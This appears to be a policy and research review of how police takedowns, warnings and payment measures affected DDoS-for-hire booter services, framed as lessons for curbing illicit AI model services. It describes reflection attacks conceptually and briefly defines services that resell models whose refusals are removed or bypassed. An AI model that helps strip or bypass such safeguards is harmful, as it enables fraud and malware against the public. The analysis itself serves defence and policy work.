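# What Suppressing DDoS-for-Hire Services Teaches About Curbing Illicit AI Model Services

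## What are booters and illicit model services, and why compare them?

A booter is a website that sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks by subscription. A DDoS attack floods a server or connection with so much traffic that its users cannot reach it. Operators often call their sites "stressers", which suggests that customers are testing how much load their own equipment can bear. "Booter" comes from gaming slang for throwing a player out of an online match. *Exploring the provision of online booter services* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2016) uses this term because it fits what customers do with the sites.

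Booters date back to at least 2005. Since about 2014, police forces, payment companies and academics have tried a series of measures against them, and researchers have counted the attacks before and after, which is rarely possible with an illegal trade. People have now begun to sell subscriptions to AI models that lack the usual safety limits. The record on booters is useful for suppressing this trade too, because the available measures are much the same.

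### What a booter sells, and to whom

Hutchings and Clayton surveyed the market in 2014 and found 63 booter sites. The median price of the cheapest plan was $4 for up to a month. These plans typically allowed ten-minute attacks on one target at a time, while more expensive plans allowed longer attacks and several targets at once. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical price of $10 to $20 a month for attacks strong enough to disrupt a home connection or a website without specialist protection. NightmareStresser, which the US Justice Department seized in September 2026, had more than 550,000 users and charged from €25 to €19,999, according to experts cited in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026).

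Ordering an attack is easy. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) describes the process. The customer finds a booter through a search engine or a hacking forum, opens an account and pays, at that time by PayPal or Bitcoin. A web form then asks for the victim's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and offers a menu of attack types. The website passes the order to an attack server, which carries it out. The customer only has to supply the victim's address, and even that was for sale. In 2014 Australian police charged a 21-year-old who, they alleged, had taken players' IP addresses from an online game's servers and received 880 payments for the data.

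Most customers want to win a game or annoy somebody who beat them at one. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes the services as used almost entirely to disrupt gaming opponents, with a small share of more serious uses such as extortion. Karami and colleagues obtained leaked or scraped records from three booters, which together had fewer than 7,000 paying subscribers and more than 600,000 attacks. They found that the targets were mainly home connections and gaming servers. According to other research cited by Collier and colleagues (2019), home users made up 89% of victims in the United States and 98% in the United Kingdom. But teenagers have also used booters to knock out online exams, and NightmareStresser's targets included government agencies.

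These customers are not skilled, and they take few precautions. After the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) seized 49 booter domains in December 2022, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, logged continuing visits to those domains and to others that police took over later. Only 2.28% of 2.7 million visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Vu and colleagues compare this with a Bitcoin laundering service, where more than 60% of transactions came through anonymous connections. The count misses anyone who used a private proxy, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

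### How a reflection attack works

A home computer cannot send enough traffic to drown many victims at once. Booters get around this with the reflection attack, the type that researchers most associate with them:

1. The operator compiles a list of badly configured machines around the internet that will answer a request from anyone. Some are name servers, which translate web addresses into IP addresses; others are time servers, which tell computers what time it is.
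2. The booter's attack server sends each machine on the list a small request and forges the sender's address, so that the request appears to come from the victim.
3. Each machine sends its reply to the victim. The reply is much larger than the request.
4. Replies from all the machines arrive together and fill the victim's connection, and ordinary traffic no longer gets through.

The victim receives roughly the attack server's request rate multiplied by the amplification factor, which is the size of the reply divided by the size of the request. Karami and colleagues bought attacks on their own server and measured average factors of 30 for name servers and 603 for time servers. At a factor of 30, ten megabits per second of forged requests become 300 megabits per second at the victim's end, more than many home connections can carry.

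Reflection also hides the attacker, since the victim sees only the machines that replied. It requires the attack server's hosting company to let customers forge sender addresses. Booters also use methods such as botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and floods sent straight from an attack server to the victim. But on one large booter that Karami and colleagues monitored for eight weeks, amplified attacks made up 72% of the total.

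### What a booter needs to operate

To stay in business, a booter needs a website, a domain name, attack servers, a place to advertise, a way to take payment, and customers who believe the risk is low.

The website is the easy part to build, because the source code of many booters has leaked and a newcomer can copy it. Domain names come from ordinary registrars, the companies that sell web addresses. Of the 49 domains seized in December 2022, operators had registered 43 in the United States, 40 of them through one company, Namecheap. All fifteen booters whose attacks Karami and colleagues bought used Cloudflare, a firm that protects websites from DDoS attacks, because rival booters attack each other.

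Attack servers are a booter's main expense, but even they cost little. Karami and colleagues rented two that allowed forged addresses, for $35 and $60 a month, and found that both connected to the internet through the same provider. Many booters have no servers of their own and instead buy attack capacity from a larger booter and resell it at a mark-up. Many small sites did this with Webstresser, the most widely used booter until police closed it in 2018. Vu and colleagues found signs of the same reliance on a few large booters in the automated orders that kept reaching seized domains. Ten booters accounted for 97% of these orders. The senders could not be identified from the orders, so some may have been heavy individual users rather than resellers.

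Booters advertised openly. Hutchings and Clayton found their 63 sites through simple web searches and visits to forums, and remark that the operators wanted to be as easy to find as possible. Getting paid was harder. Customers preferred PayPal. Lizard Stresser took only Bitcoin, and 42 of the 225 support tickets in its leaked records came from people asking to pay by PayPal. A booter could hardly afford its own card processing, which Karami and colleagues report cost about $25,000 to $50,000 per account in other illicit trades. Hutchings and Clayton estimate that a typical site took in between $3,700 and $5,400 a month. The estimate assumes that every customer chose the cheapest plan, so true earnings were probably higher, but these were small businesses. Their operators were also young, with nine of the ten who gave their age between 16 and 24.

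Buying or selling an attack is a crime in most jurisdictions. The maximum sentence is ten years in the United Kingdom and Australia and potentially longer in the United States. Few people in the trade seemed to feel at risk. Five of the thirteen operators who answered Hutchings and Clayton thought their business was legal where they lived. In 2018, a user wrote in a booter's chat channel, "Relax boss the FBI aren't interested in anyone in this server" (quoted in Collier and colleagues, 2021).

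### Illicit model services

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malicious software or a convincing fraudulent email. A safety-stripped model is one whose refusals someone has removed or users routinely bypass. An illicit model service sells access to such a model for uses that are criminal or that the underlying supplier forbids, even if the law allows them. The seller can alter an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and run it. Alternatively, the seller can use an account with a company that runs a model, bypass the refusals and resell the access.

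Set beside the booter's list, the needs of such a service look familiar, though the grounds for saying so differ from row to row.

| Need | Booter | Illicit model service | Grounds for the model column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopfront | Website and domain name | Website, app or chat channel | Inferred from booters |
| Something to sell | Attack servers and a list of reflecting machines, or capacity from a larger booter | An open-weight model and hardware to run it, or an account with a model provider | Follows from the definition |
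| Place to advertise | Search engines, forums, chat channels | Wherever likely customers look | Inferred from booters |
| Way to take payment | PayPal at first, later mostly cryptocurrency | Any method that customers will use | Follows from the definition |
| Customers at ease | Belief that police ignore small users | Belief that neither police nor supplier will act | Unknown |

### Three levers, and two things that can happen

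A lever, in what follows, is a type of measure against a market. Three have done most of the work against booters.

In a takedown, police target supply by seizing or closing a service's domains or servers, with or without arresting anyone. In the American seizures, registrars and hosting firms redirected the domains so that customers who visited them saw a police notice.

Warnings aim to reduce demand by telling users and would-be users that buying an attack is a crime. The UK's National Crime Agency has bought search advertisements that appear when somebody looks for a booter, and has set up fake booters that showed new customers a warning. Elsewhere, police have sent users letters and emails or visited them at home.

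Payment interventions aim to cut off a service's revenue. A payment company, usually acting on outside reports, closes the accounts the service uses to collect money. When PayPal limits an operator's account, the operator can no longer withdraw or spend the balance, and so loses that money as well as the means of collecting more.

In practice these measures overlap. Seizing a domain and posting a police notice on it both removes a supplier and warns its customers, and police often use several measures in the same week. In April 2026, forces from 21 countries took down 53 domains, made four arrests and sent more than 75,000 warning letters and emails, as Security Affairs reported in *Operation PowerOFF* (2026), quoting Europol, the European Union's police agency. If attacks fall after several measures are used together, it is hard to say which one caused the drop.

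Deterrence occurs when people refrain from an act because they expect to suffer for it. A driver who slows down for a speed camera is deterred, and the perceived chance of a fine may matter more than its size. Hutchings and Clayton report that, in research on computer crime, offenders give more weight to the chance of detection, which they generally think is low, than to the severity of the penalty. A ten-year maximum sentence therefore does little to deter someone who is sure they won't be caught.

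Displacement is the movement of sellers or customers to another service, method, place or payment system after a countermeasure. For example, if a town sends traffic wardens to one crowded street, drivers might start parking around the corner. Counting cars only on the first street would make the wardens look successful, even if the town had as many badly parked cars as before. Counting visits to seized booter websites but not attacks would be the same mistake.

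Displacement may be only partial, and it can leave those who move worse off. A driver who parks around the corner has further to walk. A booter customer who loses an account may also lose the money in it, and then has to find another site and decide whether to trust it.

### Why compare them, and why the comparison may fail

One reason to compare the two trades is that their customers may be similar. A booter charges about the price of a lunch for DDoS attacks that the buyer could not carry out alone. If illicit model services also depend on cheap subscriptions and unskilled buyers, then a modest obstacle, such as a website going offline or a refused payment, might deter many of those buyers. For model services, this is so far an inference from booters, and it depends on what the services charge and who uses them.

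The other reason to compare them is that many services depend on the same suppliers. Booters relied on Namecheap, Cloudflare, PayPal and the larger booters that sold them capacity. A service that resells access to a company's model necessarily depends on that company in the same way. Pressure on one supplier can affect dozens of sellers whom the police would otherwise have to find one by one.

At least two differences could undermine the comparison. Buying a DDoS attack is a crime in most countries, but putting a question to a model that does not refuse may not break any law. A customer who loses a model service may also be able to download an open-weight model and run it at home.

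The last difference is that reflection attacks leave public traces, while a customer's conversation with a safety-stripped model leaves none that outsiders can count. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a research group, runs machines that pose as badly configured servers. When a booter tries to use one in an attack, the machine records the victim and passes no attack traffic on. Many booters also display a running count of their attacks to impress customers. Researchers can use these two sources to tell whether a measure reduced the number of attacks across the whole market.

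## Did police takedowns reduce attacks, and for how long?

Attacks fell after most of the large takedowns, but only for weeks. After the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, attacks ran about a third below their expected level for ten weeks. The seizure of 49 domains in December 2022 reduced attacks for six weeks at most, and researchers detected no effect from a smaller wave in May 2023. How much of each fall the police caused is less certain, partly because the two largest waves came just before Christmas, when attacks sometimes fall anyway.

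### How researchers count attacks

Nobody has a complete count of DDoS attacks. Researchers work with partial counts from honeypots, security companies and the booters themselves.

Hopscotch, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's network of decoy machines, known as honeypots, has run since 2014. Collier and colleagues count an attack when any one machine receives more than five packets that name the same victim, and treat it as over once 15 minutes pass without another packet. They class anything smaller as a scan for machines to abuse. A second network, AmpPot, works in much the same way.

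Collier and colleagues checked how many attacks their honeypots missed by comparing their records with a leaked log from Webstresser. The honeypots had recorded 97% of the attacks that used three common protocols, but only a third of all the attacks in the log that looked like reflection. Most of the gap came from a single attack type whose workings are unclear. In *The Age of DDoScovery*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) compared ten sets of attack data and found that only a little over half of the targets recorded by either of the two honeypot networks also appeared in the other's records.

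Security companies see a wider range of attacks than honeypots do. Netscout, which sells DDoS protection, receives alerts from more than 500 internet providers and 1,500 other businesses. These alerts include floods sent straight to the victim, which honeypots cannot record. But Netscout shares only alerts of medium severity or higher, and a booter attack of five or ten minutes may not trigger one.

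Researchers have also recorded the booters' own running attack totals every week since November 2017, though Webstresser did not publish one. Operators have a motive to inflate these totals, so Collier and colleagues checked them for signs of fabrication. They excluded one booter whose totals were repeatedly multiples of 1,000, and found that the totals from the ten busiest sites varied irregularly, as real counts would. The weekly totals were also moderately correlated with the honeypot data (0.47).

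Even if honeypots miss some attacks, they can still show how much a takedown reduced attacks. As long as they miss the same share every week, the percentage change in recorded attacks matches the change in all attacks. The estimate is wrong if that share changes, for instance because booters switch from reflection to methods that honeypots cannot record.

### Estimating the attacks that would have happened

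Comparing the week before a takedown with the week after is not enough. Attack numbers were growing for most of this period, and they vary with school holidays. Nor is there a control group, since a large takedown affects the whole market at once. Both main studies of attack numbers therefore use an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a model to the weekly counts, with terms for the trend and the season, and add a term for the weeks after the measure. In simplified form:

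log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b × t + month effect + c × D(t)

The starting level is a, and b is the growth per week. D(t) equals 1 in the weeks when the measure is assumed to be working and 0 otherwise, so c measures the change in those weeks that the trend and season do not explain. Because the model works in logarithms, exp(c) − 1 gives the effect as a proportion. For December 2018, Collier and colleagues estimated c at −0.393. Since exp(−0.393) is about 0.675, attacks were roughly 32% below the level predicted from trend and season alone.

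In the same model, the trend coefficient b is 0.010, which means attacks grew by about 1% a week, or 68% a year. If attacks had stayed flat for ten weeks, they would have ended nearly 10% below the trend.

Both studies use negative binomial regression. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson, assumes that events occur independently and that the variance equals the mean. Under those assumptions, if 100,000 attacks were expected in a week, the actual count would typically differ from that by only about 300. Real attack counts swing by thousands, so almost any change would look statistically significant under a Poisson model. The negative binomial lets the variance grow faster than the mean, which gives wider, more realistic margins of error.

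### The takedowns of 2016 to 2018

Collier and colleagues fitted their model to honeypot attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019 and found five periods in which attacks fell significantly below the level it predicted. The percentages and 95% intervals below are calculated from their coefficients. The last column multiplies the size of each drop by its duration in weeks, so a value of 3 means the total reduction equaled three weeks of attacks at the normal level.

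| Event | Date | Change in weekly attacks (95% interval) | Duration | Attacks removed, in normal weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% (−35 to −25) | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the vDOS booter | December 2017 | −24% (−32 to −15) | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Webstresser takedown | April 2018 | −21% (−30 to −12) | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai botnet | October 2018 | −40% (−46 to −34) | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
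| Seizure of 15 domains | December 2018 | −32% (−37 to −27) | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The longest drop followed a forum owner's decision rather than a police seizure. After a phone call with an FBI agent, the owner of HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, banned booter advertisements and removed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. Collier and colleagues treat this as a form of takedown because it closed many shopfronts at once and made working booters harder to find. But the drop lasted 13 weeks, until late January 2017, and overlapped with a December 2016 operation against booter customers, in which police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and questioned and cautioned 101. The model has no separate term for that operation, so the operation could account for some of the drop.

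Closing Webstresser had much less effect, even though it was the largest booter on the market. Attacks began to fall only after two weeks, and the drop lasted three weeks. In the Netherlands, attacks rose by 146% for four weeks, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. These extra attacks also made the measured worldwide drop smaller.

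The seizures of December 2018 took seven working booters offline, including two of the three largest. The attack counts reported by booters fell sharply, recovered a little and stayed low until March 2019, when one of the seized sites returned under a similar name. After that, the reported counts climbed again while the honeypot counts stayed fairly flat. Collier and colleagues attribute the difference to a move from reflection attacks to botnets, which the honeypots did not detect. If so, the honeypot counts make the drop in attacks look longer than it was.

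Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. Attacks fell after the two sentencings in the table, but the model shows no significant dip after the sentencing of the operators of Titanium Stresser in April 2017 or Lizard Stresser in March 2018. It also shows none after the first Mirai sentencing in September 2018, although that case concerned the same botnet as one of the sentencings in the table, which had disrupted Twitter and Netflix two years before. The drop in October 2018 varied widely between countries, from 47% in Poland to no significant change in France or Russia. Collier and colleagues also note that other events at the time may have disrupted the market.

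### Why a traffic study of the same seizures found less

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber et al., 2019) studied the December 2018 seizures using traffic records from two internet providers and an internet exchange, where networks hand traffic to each other. It compared the 30 days before the seizures with the 30 days after, and did the same with 40-day periods.

Requests to machines that attackers can use to amplify traffic fell steeply. At the exchange, requests to memcached servers, which can amplify traffic far more than name servers can, dropped to 23% of their earlier level over the 30-day window. At one provider, requests to time servers dropped to 40%. But the traffic these machines sent to victims did not fall significantly, nor did the number of systems under attack. Kopp and colleagues conclude that seizing websites does little for victims, because the machines stay online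 and other attackers can use them.

This result counts against the seizures having worked, but the study could easily have missed a fall in ordinary booter attacks. To avoid false alarms, Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if more than ten time servers were sending it over one gigabit per second in total. When they bought attacks on their own network, the cheaper plans averaged 1.44 gigabits per second, and only about 19% of the time-server traffic reached them over the exchange's shared links. On those averages, a typical cheap attack would have shown up at the exchange as less than 0.3 gigabits per second, too little to be counted.

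Attacks through time servers changed less, so a count of their victims would largely miss the December 2018 drop. Collier and colleagues found that most of that drop came from attacks through LDAP, a protocol for looking up directory entries, and a smaller part came from attacks through name servers.

The choice of dates is also a problem. Collier and colleagues suggest that Kopp and colleagues found a smaller effect because data from October to January cannot account for seasonal changes. Their own results suggest a more serious problem, because in their model attacks were already 40% below normal in the eight weeks before the seizures. Comparing the weeks on either side therefore means comparing two periods of unusually few attacks. Leaving season and growth aside, attacks rose from about 60% of normal before the seizures to 68% afterwards, so a simple comparison would find no fall.

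The timing also weakens the case that the FBI's seizures reduced attacks. They came eight weeks into an 18-week slump, so something else must have started it. The seizures may have kept the slump from ending sooner, but the honeypot counts alone are not enough to establish that.

The studies would disagree somewhat even if they used the same dates, because their instruments record different attacks. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021) compared attacks at an internet exchange with the records of a worldwide honeypot network. The honeypots recorded 8.18% of the exchange's attacks, and the exchange data contained less than 1% of the honeypots' targets. The exchange data excluded anything under one gigabit per second, while the honeypots picked up many small events, including scans. Small attacks on home connections may have fallen in December 2018 while large ones did not. The small attacks are the better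 test of a takedown, because DDoS-for-hire services mostly serve annoyed gamers.

### The waves of December 2022 and May 2023

Researchers were better able to measure the effects of the next large operation. Vu and colleagues had helped the police identify the largest booters beforehand, and they applied the same kind of model to four datasets covering July 2021 to June 2023. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

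For the first wave, attacks in the Hopscotch data ran about 39% below the expected level, based on a coefficient of −0.4991 (exp(−0.4991) − 1 ≈ −0.39). The coefficient's 95% interval, −0.972 to −0.026, converts to a fall of between 62% and 3%, so this dataset alone is consistent with both a large fall and almost no change. The other coefficients convert in the same way. The last column shows Vu and colleagues' estimates for Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown.

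| Dataset | December 2022 wave | May 2023 wave | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% (−62 to −3) | +27% (−27 to +121) | −37% (−58 to −4) |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% (−63 to −13) | −33% (−58 to +9) | +24% (−14 to +79) |
| Netscout alerts, UDP attacks | −16% (−26 to −4) | +3% (−10 to +17) | −18% (−26 to −8) |
| Netscout alerts, TCP attacks | −1% (−8 to +6) | +3% (−4 to +11) | −20% (−26 to −15) |
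| Booters' own counters | −13% (−20 to −5) | 0% (−9 to +9) | −9% (−18 to +1) |

UDP and TCP are two basic methods of sending data over the internet, and reflection attacks use UDP. After the first wave, UDP attacks or total attacks fell significantly in all four datasets, by between 13% and 43%. The wide range makes sense because the datasets cover different attacks. Honeypots record only reflection attacks, so a drop in booter attacks should show up most clearly there. Netscout's alerts include many attacks unrelated to booters. The booters' counters cover every attack type and include the two largest sites, which survived both waves and carried out more than half of all self-reported attacks.

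The drop lasted about six weeks at most. The Hopscotch count had recovered by February 2023, and it then rose above its old level. Even if the larger honeypot estimates are right, a 43% drop over six weeks removed only about 2.6 normal weeks' worth of attacks. Based on the booters' counters, the figure is 0.8 weeks.

Vu and colleagues write that the recovery took about as long as in 2018. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, also compares the six-week recovery to 2018. But Collier and colleagues reported a drop of at least ten weeks after the 2018 seizures, and four of the later study's six authors also worked on the earlier one. Neither the later study nor the blog post explains the difference. If the ten-week figure is right, the 2022 takedown had a shorter effect even though police seized three times as many domains. One likely reason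 is that the 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, while the two largest in 2022 stayed open.

None of the May 2023 estimates is statistically significant, but this does not rule out an effect. The honeypot data are too noisy to show whether attacks fell. The Hopscotch interval, for example, runs from a fall of a quarter to a doubling. The intervals for Netscout's alerts and the booters' counters are much narrower, and they make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely. A small effect would be expected, since only 11 booters were affected and all of them soon reopened.

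### Did the takedowns cause the falls?

In their 2019 study, Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell below the model's predictions, added a term for each one, and then matched the periods to events in the news. They did not start from a list of takedowns and test each one. This order is a weakness, because a significant coefficient shows that the dip was real but not that the matching event caused it.

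Coincidence alone is a poor explanation for all five dips starting within two weeks after a police action, court case or closure. Collier and colleagues mark 12 such events in the modelled period, not counting an advertising campaign. The two weeks after each event cover about 24 of the roughly 150 weeks, or one week in six. If dips fell at random, the chance of all five starting in those weeks would be less than one in 7,000. The real chance is higher, because neither dips nor police operations fall at random.

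Christmas is a more serious rival explanation. A seasonal model needs data on normal Christmases, and these models had almost none. The 2019 study covers three Christmases, one within the 13 weeks after the HackForums closure, one within the three weeks after the vDOS sentencing, and one within the ten weeks after the FBI seizures. The 2025 study covers two Christmases and has a special term for each. If attacks usually drop in late December, the estimated effect of the takedown will include part of that drop.

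It is unclear whether attacks usually rise or fall at that time of year. The FBI timed its 2018 takedown for mid-December because it expected attacks to rise over the holidays. But *Global DDoS-for-hire Takedown*, Kristoff's analysis for Netscout, describes an end-of-year decline that goes back many years. Vu and colleagues also call declines around Christmas quite common, so they treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper bound.

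In the Christmas 2021 column, which covers a period without a takedown, attacks in the Hopscotch data fell by 37%, compared with 39% the next Christmas, when there was one. Netscout's UDP attacks fell slightly more in 2021 than in 2022. Vu and colleagues describe the 2021 drop in Netscout's data as milder, and UDP attacks reached their lowest level in the series in December 2022, but the model's estimates for the two years are almost the same.

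Comparing UDP with TCP attacks gives better evidence that the takedown reduced attacks. In Netscout's data, both kinds fell by about a fifth at Christmas 2021, as one would expect if attackers were taking a break. In December 2022, UDP attacks fell by 16% and TCP attacks barely changed, according to a model that adjusts for trend and season. A takedown of booters should have this effect because they rely heavily on UDP. However, the raw TCP count also fell, from about 300,000 a week to 240,000. In the model, trend and season account for that drop, but there was little data to estimate them.

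The timing also supports the view that the takedown reduced attacks. Kristoff found that attacks through time servers dropped suddenly around 15 December 2022, to an average 40% below the earlier level. The decline a year before had been gradual, with no clear turning point. Attacks also dropped suddenly on a large American broadband provider and a large European hosting company, both of which serve the sort of people that booter customers like to attack. But Kristoff called the worldwide decrease only "probable", because the seasonal decline partly hides the effect of the takedown.

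Collier and colleagues rely partly on differences between countries, but other results in the same table contradict two of their explanations. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and 29% in Germany, but not significantly in Russia, which they think fits Russia's attitude to extradition. Yet attacks on Russia fell by a third after the December 2018 seizures. France showed no significant change after those seizures, which they think may be because French speakers have their own booters. But when HackForums, an English-language site, closed its booter section, France had the largest drop of the seven countries studied, at 52%.

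Their other arguments are stronger. The booters' counters dropped at the same times as the honeypot counts and for similar periods, even though the two datasets have quite different faults. The number of booters going offline also jumped after the Webstresser takedown and again after the December 2018 seizures. Many of the falls in attacks were concentrated in one or two protocols, as would happen if particular booters with their own preferred methods had disappeared. A general loss of customer interest would more likely have reduced attacks across all protocols.

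Seasonal changes cannot explain the whole record either. The HackForums drop began in October, the Webstresser drop came in spring, and the slump after the 2018 seizures lasted until the end of February, long after schools had reopened. Most likely, the large takedowns did reduce attacks, but by less than the headline percentages, especially in December 2022.

The effect is hard to find in longer-term data. Hiesgen and colleagues plotted reflection attacks from 2019 to mid-2023 using data from two honeypot networks, Netscout, the security company Akamai and an internet exchange. All five series were low in January 2023, but only three dipped after the May 2023 wave. They call the effect of the two operations "indeterminate" and find no lasting downward trend. They did not fit a statistical model with terms for the takedowns, so their charts would not reveal a modest effect lasting a few weeks.

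Their charts show larger changes that had little to do with police. Reflection attacks rose during the pandemic year of 2020 and fell through 2021. These attacks depend on forged sender addresses, and from 2021 network operators worked together to stop customers forging them. Netscout credits this effort with a 17% decrease in reflection attacks in 2022. That percentage is smaller than some of the takedown estimates, but it applies to a whole year.

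### Seizures since 2023

Police did not stop after the second wave. The main operations against booters from 2018 to 2025 were these:

| Date | Action | Published estimate of the effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Webstresser seized, alleged administrators arrested in four countries | Yes |
| December 2018 | 15 domains seized, three operators arrested | Yes |
| December 2022 | 49 domains seized, six people charged in the United States and one arrested in Britain | Yes |
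| May 2023 | 13 domains seized | Yes, not significant |
| April 2024 | One booter seized in Germany, operators arrested | None found |
| November 2024 | A site that reviewed DDoS services seized, two arrests in Germany | None found |
| December 2024 | 27 booters seized, three operators arrested | None found |
| May 2025 | Nine domains seized, four administrators arrested in Poland | None found |

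Vu and colleagues list the police actions up to December 2024. The last involved 15 countries, according to SC Media's *Law enforcement takes down 'DDoS-for-Hire' sites in Operation PowerOFF*. The list omits the earlier closure of DigitalStress, which TechRadar's *Europol announces takedown of major DDoS-for-hire network* says was widely recognised as the world's largest DDoS site at the time.

The May 2025 entry comes from the U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*, which also reports that several of those arrested in Poland had run sites that American authorities had already seized. By then, more than 75 domains had been seized in four years. Another large action followed in April 2026.

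Police takedowns have become more frequent. More than four years passed between the Webstresser takedown and the wave of December 2022, with one large operation in between, whereas police carried out three operations in 2024. More frequent takedowns might keep attacks down for longer, because each new one could arrive before the market had recovered from the last. Each takedown might also have less effect, as in May 2023, if the remaining operators are the ones best prepared to reopen. We cannot tell from the published attack counts which has happened, because the data from Vu and colleagues and from Hiesgen and colleagues both stop in mid-2023. The official announcements of later operations include domains, arrests and users identified, but not whether attacks fell.

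## Where did booter operators and customers go after a takedown?

Just over half of the booters that police seized in December 2022 reopened, typically within a day, but most of their visitors never reached the new sites. Attacks still returned to their old level in about six weeks. Either other sellers were now supplying the attacks, or the lost visitors had never bought many of them.

### How quickly operators reopened

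A domain seizure takes away a booter's address but not necessarily its servers or customer records. In December 2018, the FBI seized the domain of a booter from which Kopp and colleagues had bought attacks. Its operator had registered a spare domain in June and left it unused. Three days after the seizure, the spare domain entered a list of the world's million most popular websites, and the researchers' old login still worked on the new site.

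Vu and colleagues tracked how quickly booters returned after the two later waves by watching their Telegram channels for new addresses. For each booter, they measured the time from the seizure to reopening and the time from registering a new domain to reopening. The second measure excludes eight old domains that operators reused.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
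| Booters that reopened | 25 | 11 |
| Seizure to reopening, median (mean) | 19 hours (66) | 42 hours (50) |
| New registration to reopening, median (mean) | 8 hours (59) | 2 hours (11) |
| Seized domains registered in the United States | 43 of 49 | 9 of 13 |
| Seized domains registered through Namecheap | 40 of 49 | 7 of 13 |

In December, 19 of the new domains closely resembled the old ones, usually with only the ending changed, such as from .com to .net. Operators erased their logs, asked customers to open new accounts and added days to subscriptions to make up for lost time.

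By May, operators needed only two hours to get a new domain working, which Vu and colleagues take as a sign that they were better prepared. Yet they took longer to reopen overall, at 42 hours. If setup took only about two of those hours, most of the time must have passed before they registered a new domain. Some operators waited a few days to see what police would do next, and such caution could explain the delay. The samples are too small for a reliable statistical test of either change.

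Operators also relied less on American registrars, which US authorities can approach directly. The share of seized domains registered with American companies fell from 88% to 69%. Police still seized four foreign-registered domains in May, so moving only the domain did not put a booter out of reach. But in December the FBI left one booter to local police because both its domains and its hosting were outside the United States.

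All 11 booters reopened in May, but nine of them had already come back once, so police were mostly dealing with operators who had shown they would not give up easily. The reopenings therefore don't show that takedowns had stopped discouraging operators in general.

### Why other operators quit

The other 23 booters from the December wave never reopened. Two of their operators announced that they were giving up. Between them, they offered domains and source code for sale and looked for freelance programming work. The rest left without an announcement. An operator wrote on Telegram the day after the seizures that the income was risky and predicted more police action.

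Fear of arrest is only part of the explanation, because running a booter is also dull. In interviews that Collier, Clayton and colleagues drew on for *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), operators described days spent on much the same chores as any computer administrator. They rented and configured servers, scanned the internet for machines that would reflect traffic, and tested the results. When a hosting company banned them, they had to move everything elsewhere. They also had to answer customers who couldn't pay or didn't understand the menu.

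Some operators liked the work at first because it ran on "autopilot" and left them free to play games or smoke marijuana. But it taught them little and earned them no respect from skilled hackers. One said they "lost all motivation" after almost a year at a screen, where they had to "scan, filter, then filter again". A takedown adds to these chores and makes them riskier, for no extra money. In a 2021 study by Collier and colleagues, a former server manager said the 2018 seizures had made the job no longer worth the tedium.

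The interviews covered nine providers, too few to show how often people quit out of boredom. Such departures also weaken the case for crediting police with all 23 closures. Several booters left the market voluntarily in the weeks before the December 2022 seizures, and small ones rarely last long. Some of the 23 would probably have closed that winter even if the FBI had not acted.

### Why most visitors did not follow

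Before the December seizures, the targeted domains drew roughly 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks later, the replacement domains drew about 5,000. Vu and colleagues describe this as a fall of 80–90%, although their rounded daily figures imply 75–80%. The comparison is between the booters that reopened and all 48 that police had seized, so part of the fall comes from sites that never returned. Sites that did return may have lost less traffic on average.

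These figures come from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic. Its estimates for the seized domains were lower than the researchers' logs but rose and fell with them (a correlation of 0.81). The percentage changes are therefore more reliable than the daily totals.

Customers could follow a booter to its new site only if they learned the address. Operators announced new addresses on Telegram, but the researchers, who had accounts with the booters, received no emails about them. A major website that listed working booters shut down after the December wave, and search results filled with news of takedowns and legal warnings. A customer who had found a booter through a search engine and never joined its Telegram channel therefore had few ways to find the new site.

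Many visitors seem to have mistaken the police notice for a technical fault. At the time of the December seizures, sessions averaged 150 page requests, and visitors often switched browsers or disguised the one they were using, apparently to get back in. Few seem to have hidden their IP addresses, which suggests they were not practised criminals.

Most customers are not committed either. Operators told Collier and colleagues that the trade depends on large numbers of people who buy a few attacks and then stop. These customers lose little by giving up when a site disappears. Those who stayed in touch also became less active, with messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels falling from around 1,000 a week to 300 over the two months after the December wave.

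Vu and colleagues infer that at least a quarter of users already knew of several booters, and so knew where else to look. They logged visits from 653,107 internet addresses, about a quarter of which went to more than one of the sites under police control. The inference is shaky because several people in one household may share an address, which makes one visitor seem to know more sites than they do. A person whose address changes may also look like several people who each know only one site.

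The logs also record only visits to domains that police controlled, so they miss customers who went straight to a working booter. Only one of the ten seized sites that visitors most often moved to had been among the ten largest booters. Customers of the largest booters tended not to try other seized sites. They may not have known of any others, or may have found a booter that still worked.

### Small shops that depend on large ones

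Some customers lost service when police seized a different booter, because theirs bought its attack capacity from the seized one. About fifty booters operate at any time, according to Collier and colleagues, but only the top ten carry out many attacks. Smaller operators often try to run their own attack servers, find it too much trouble and go back to buying capacity from a larger booter.

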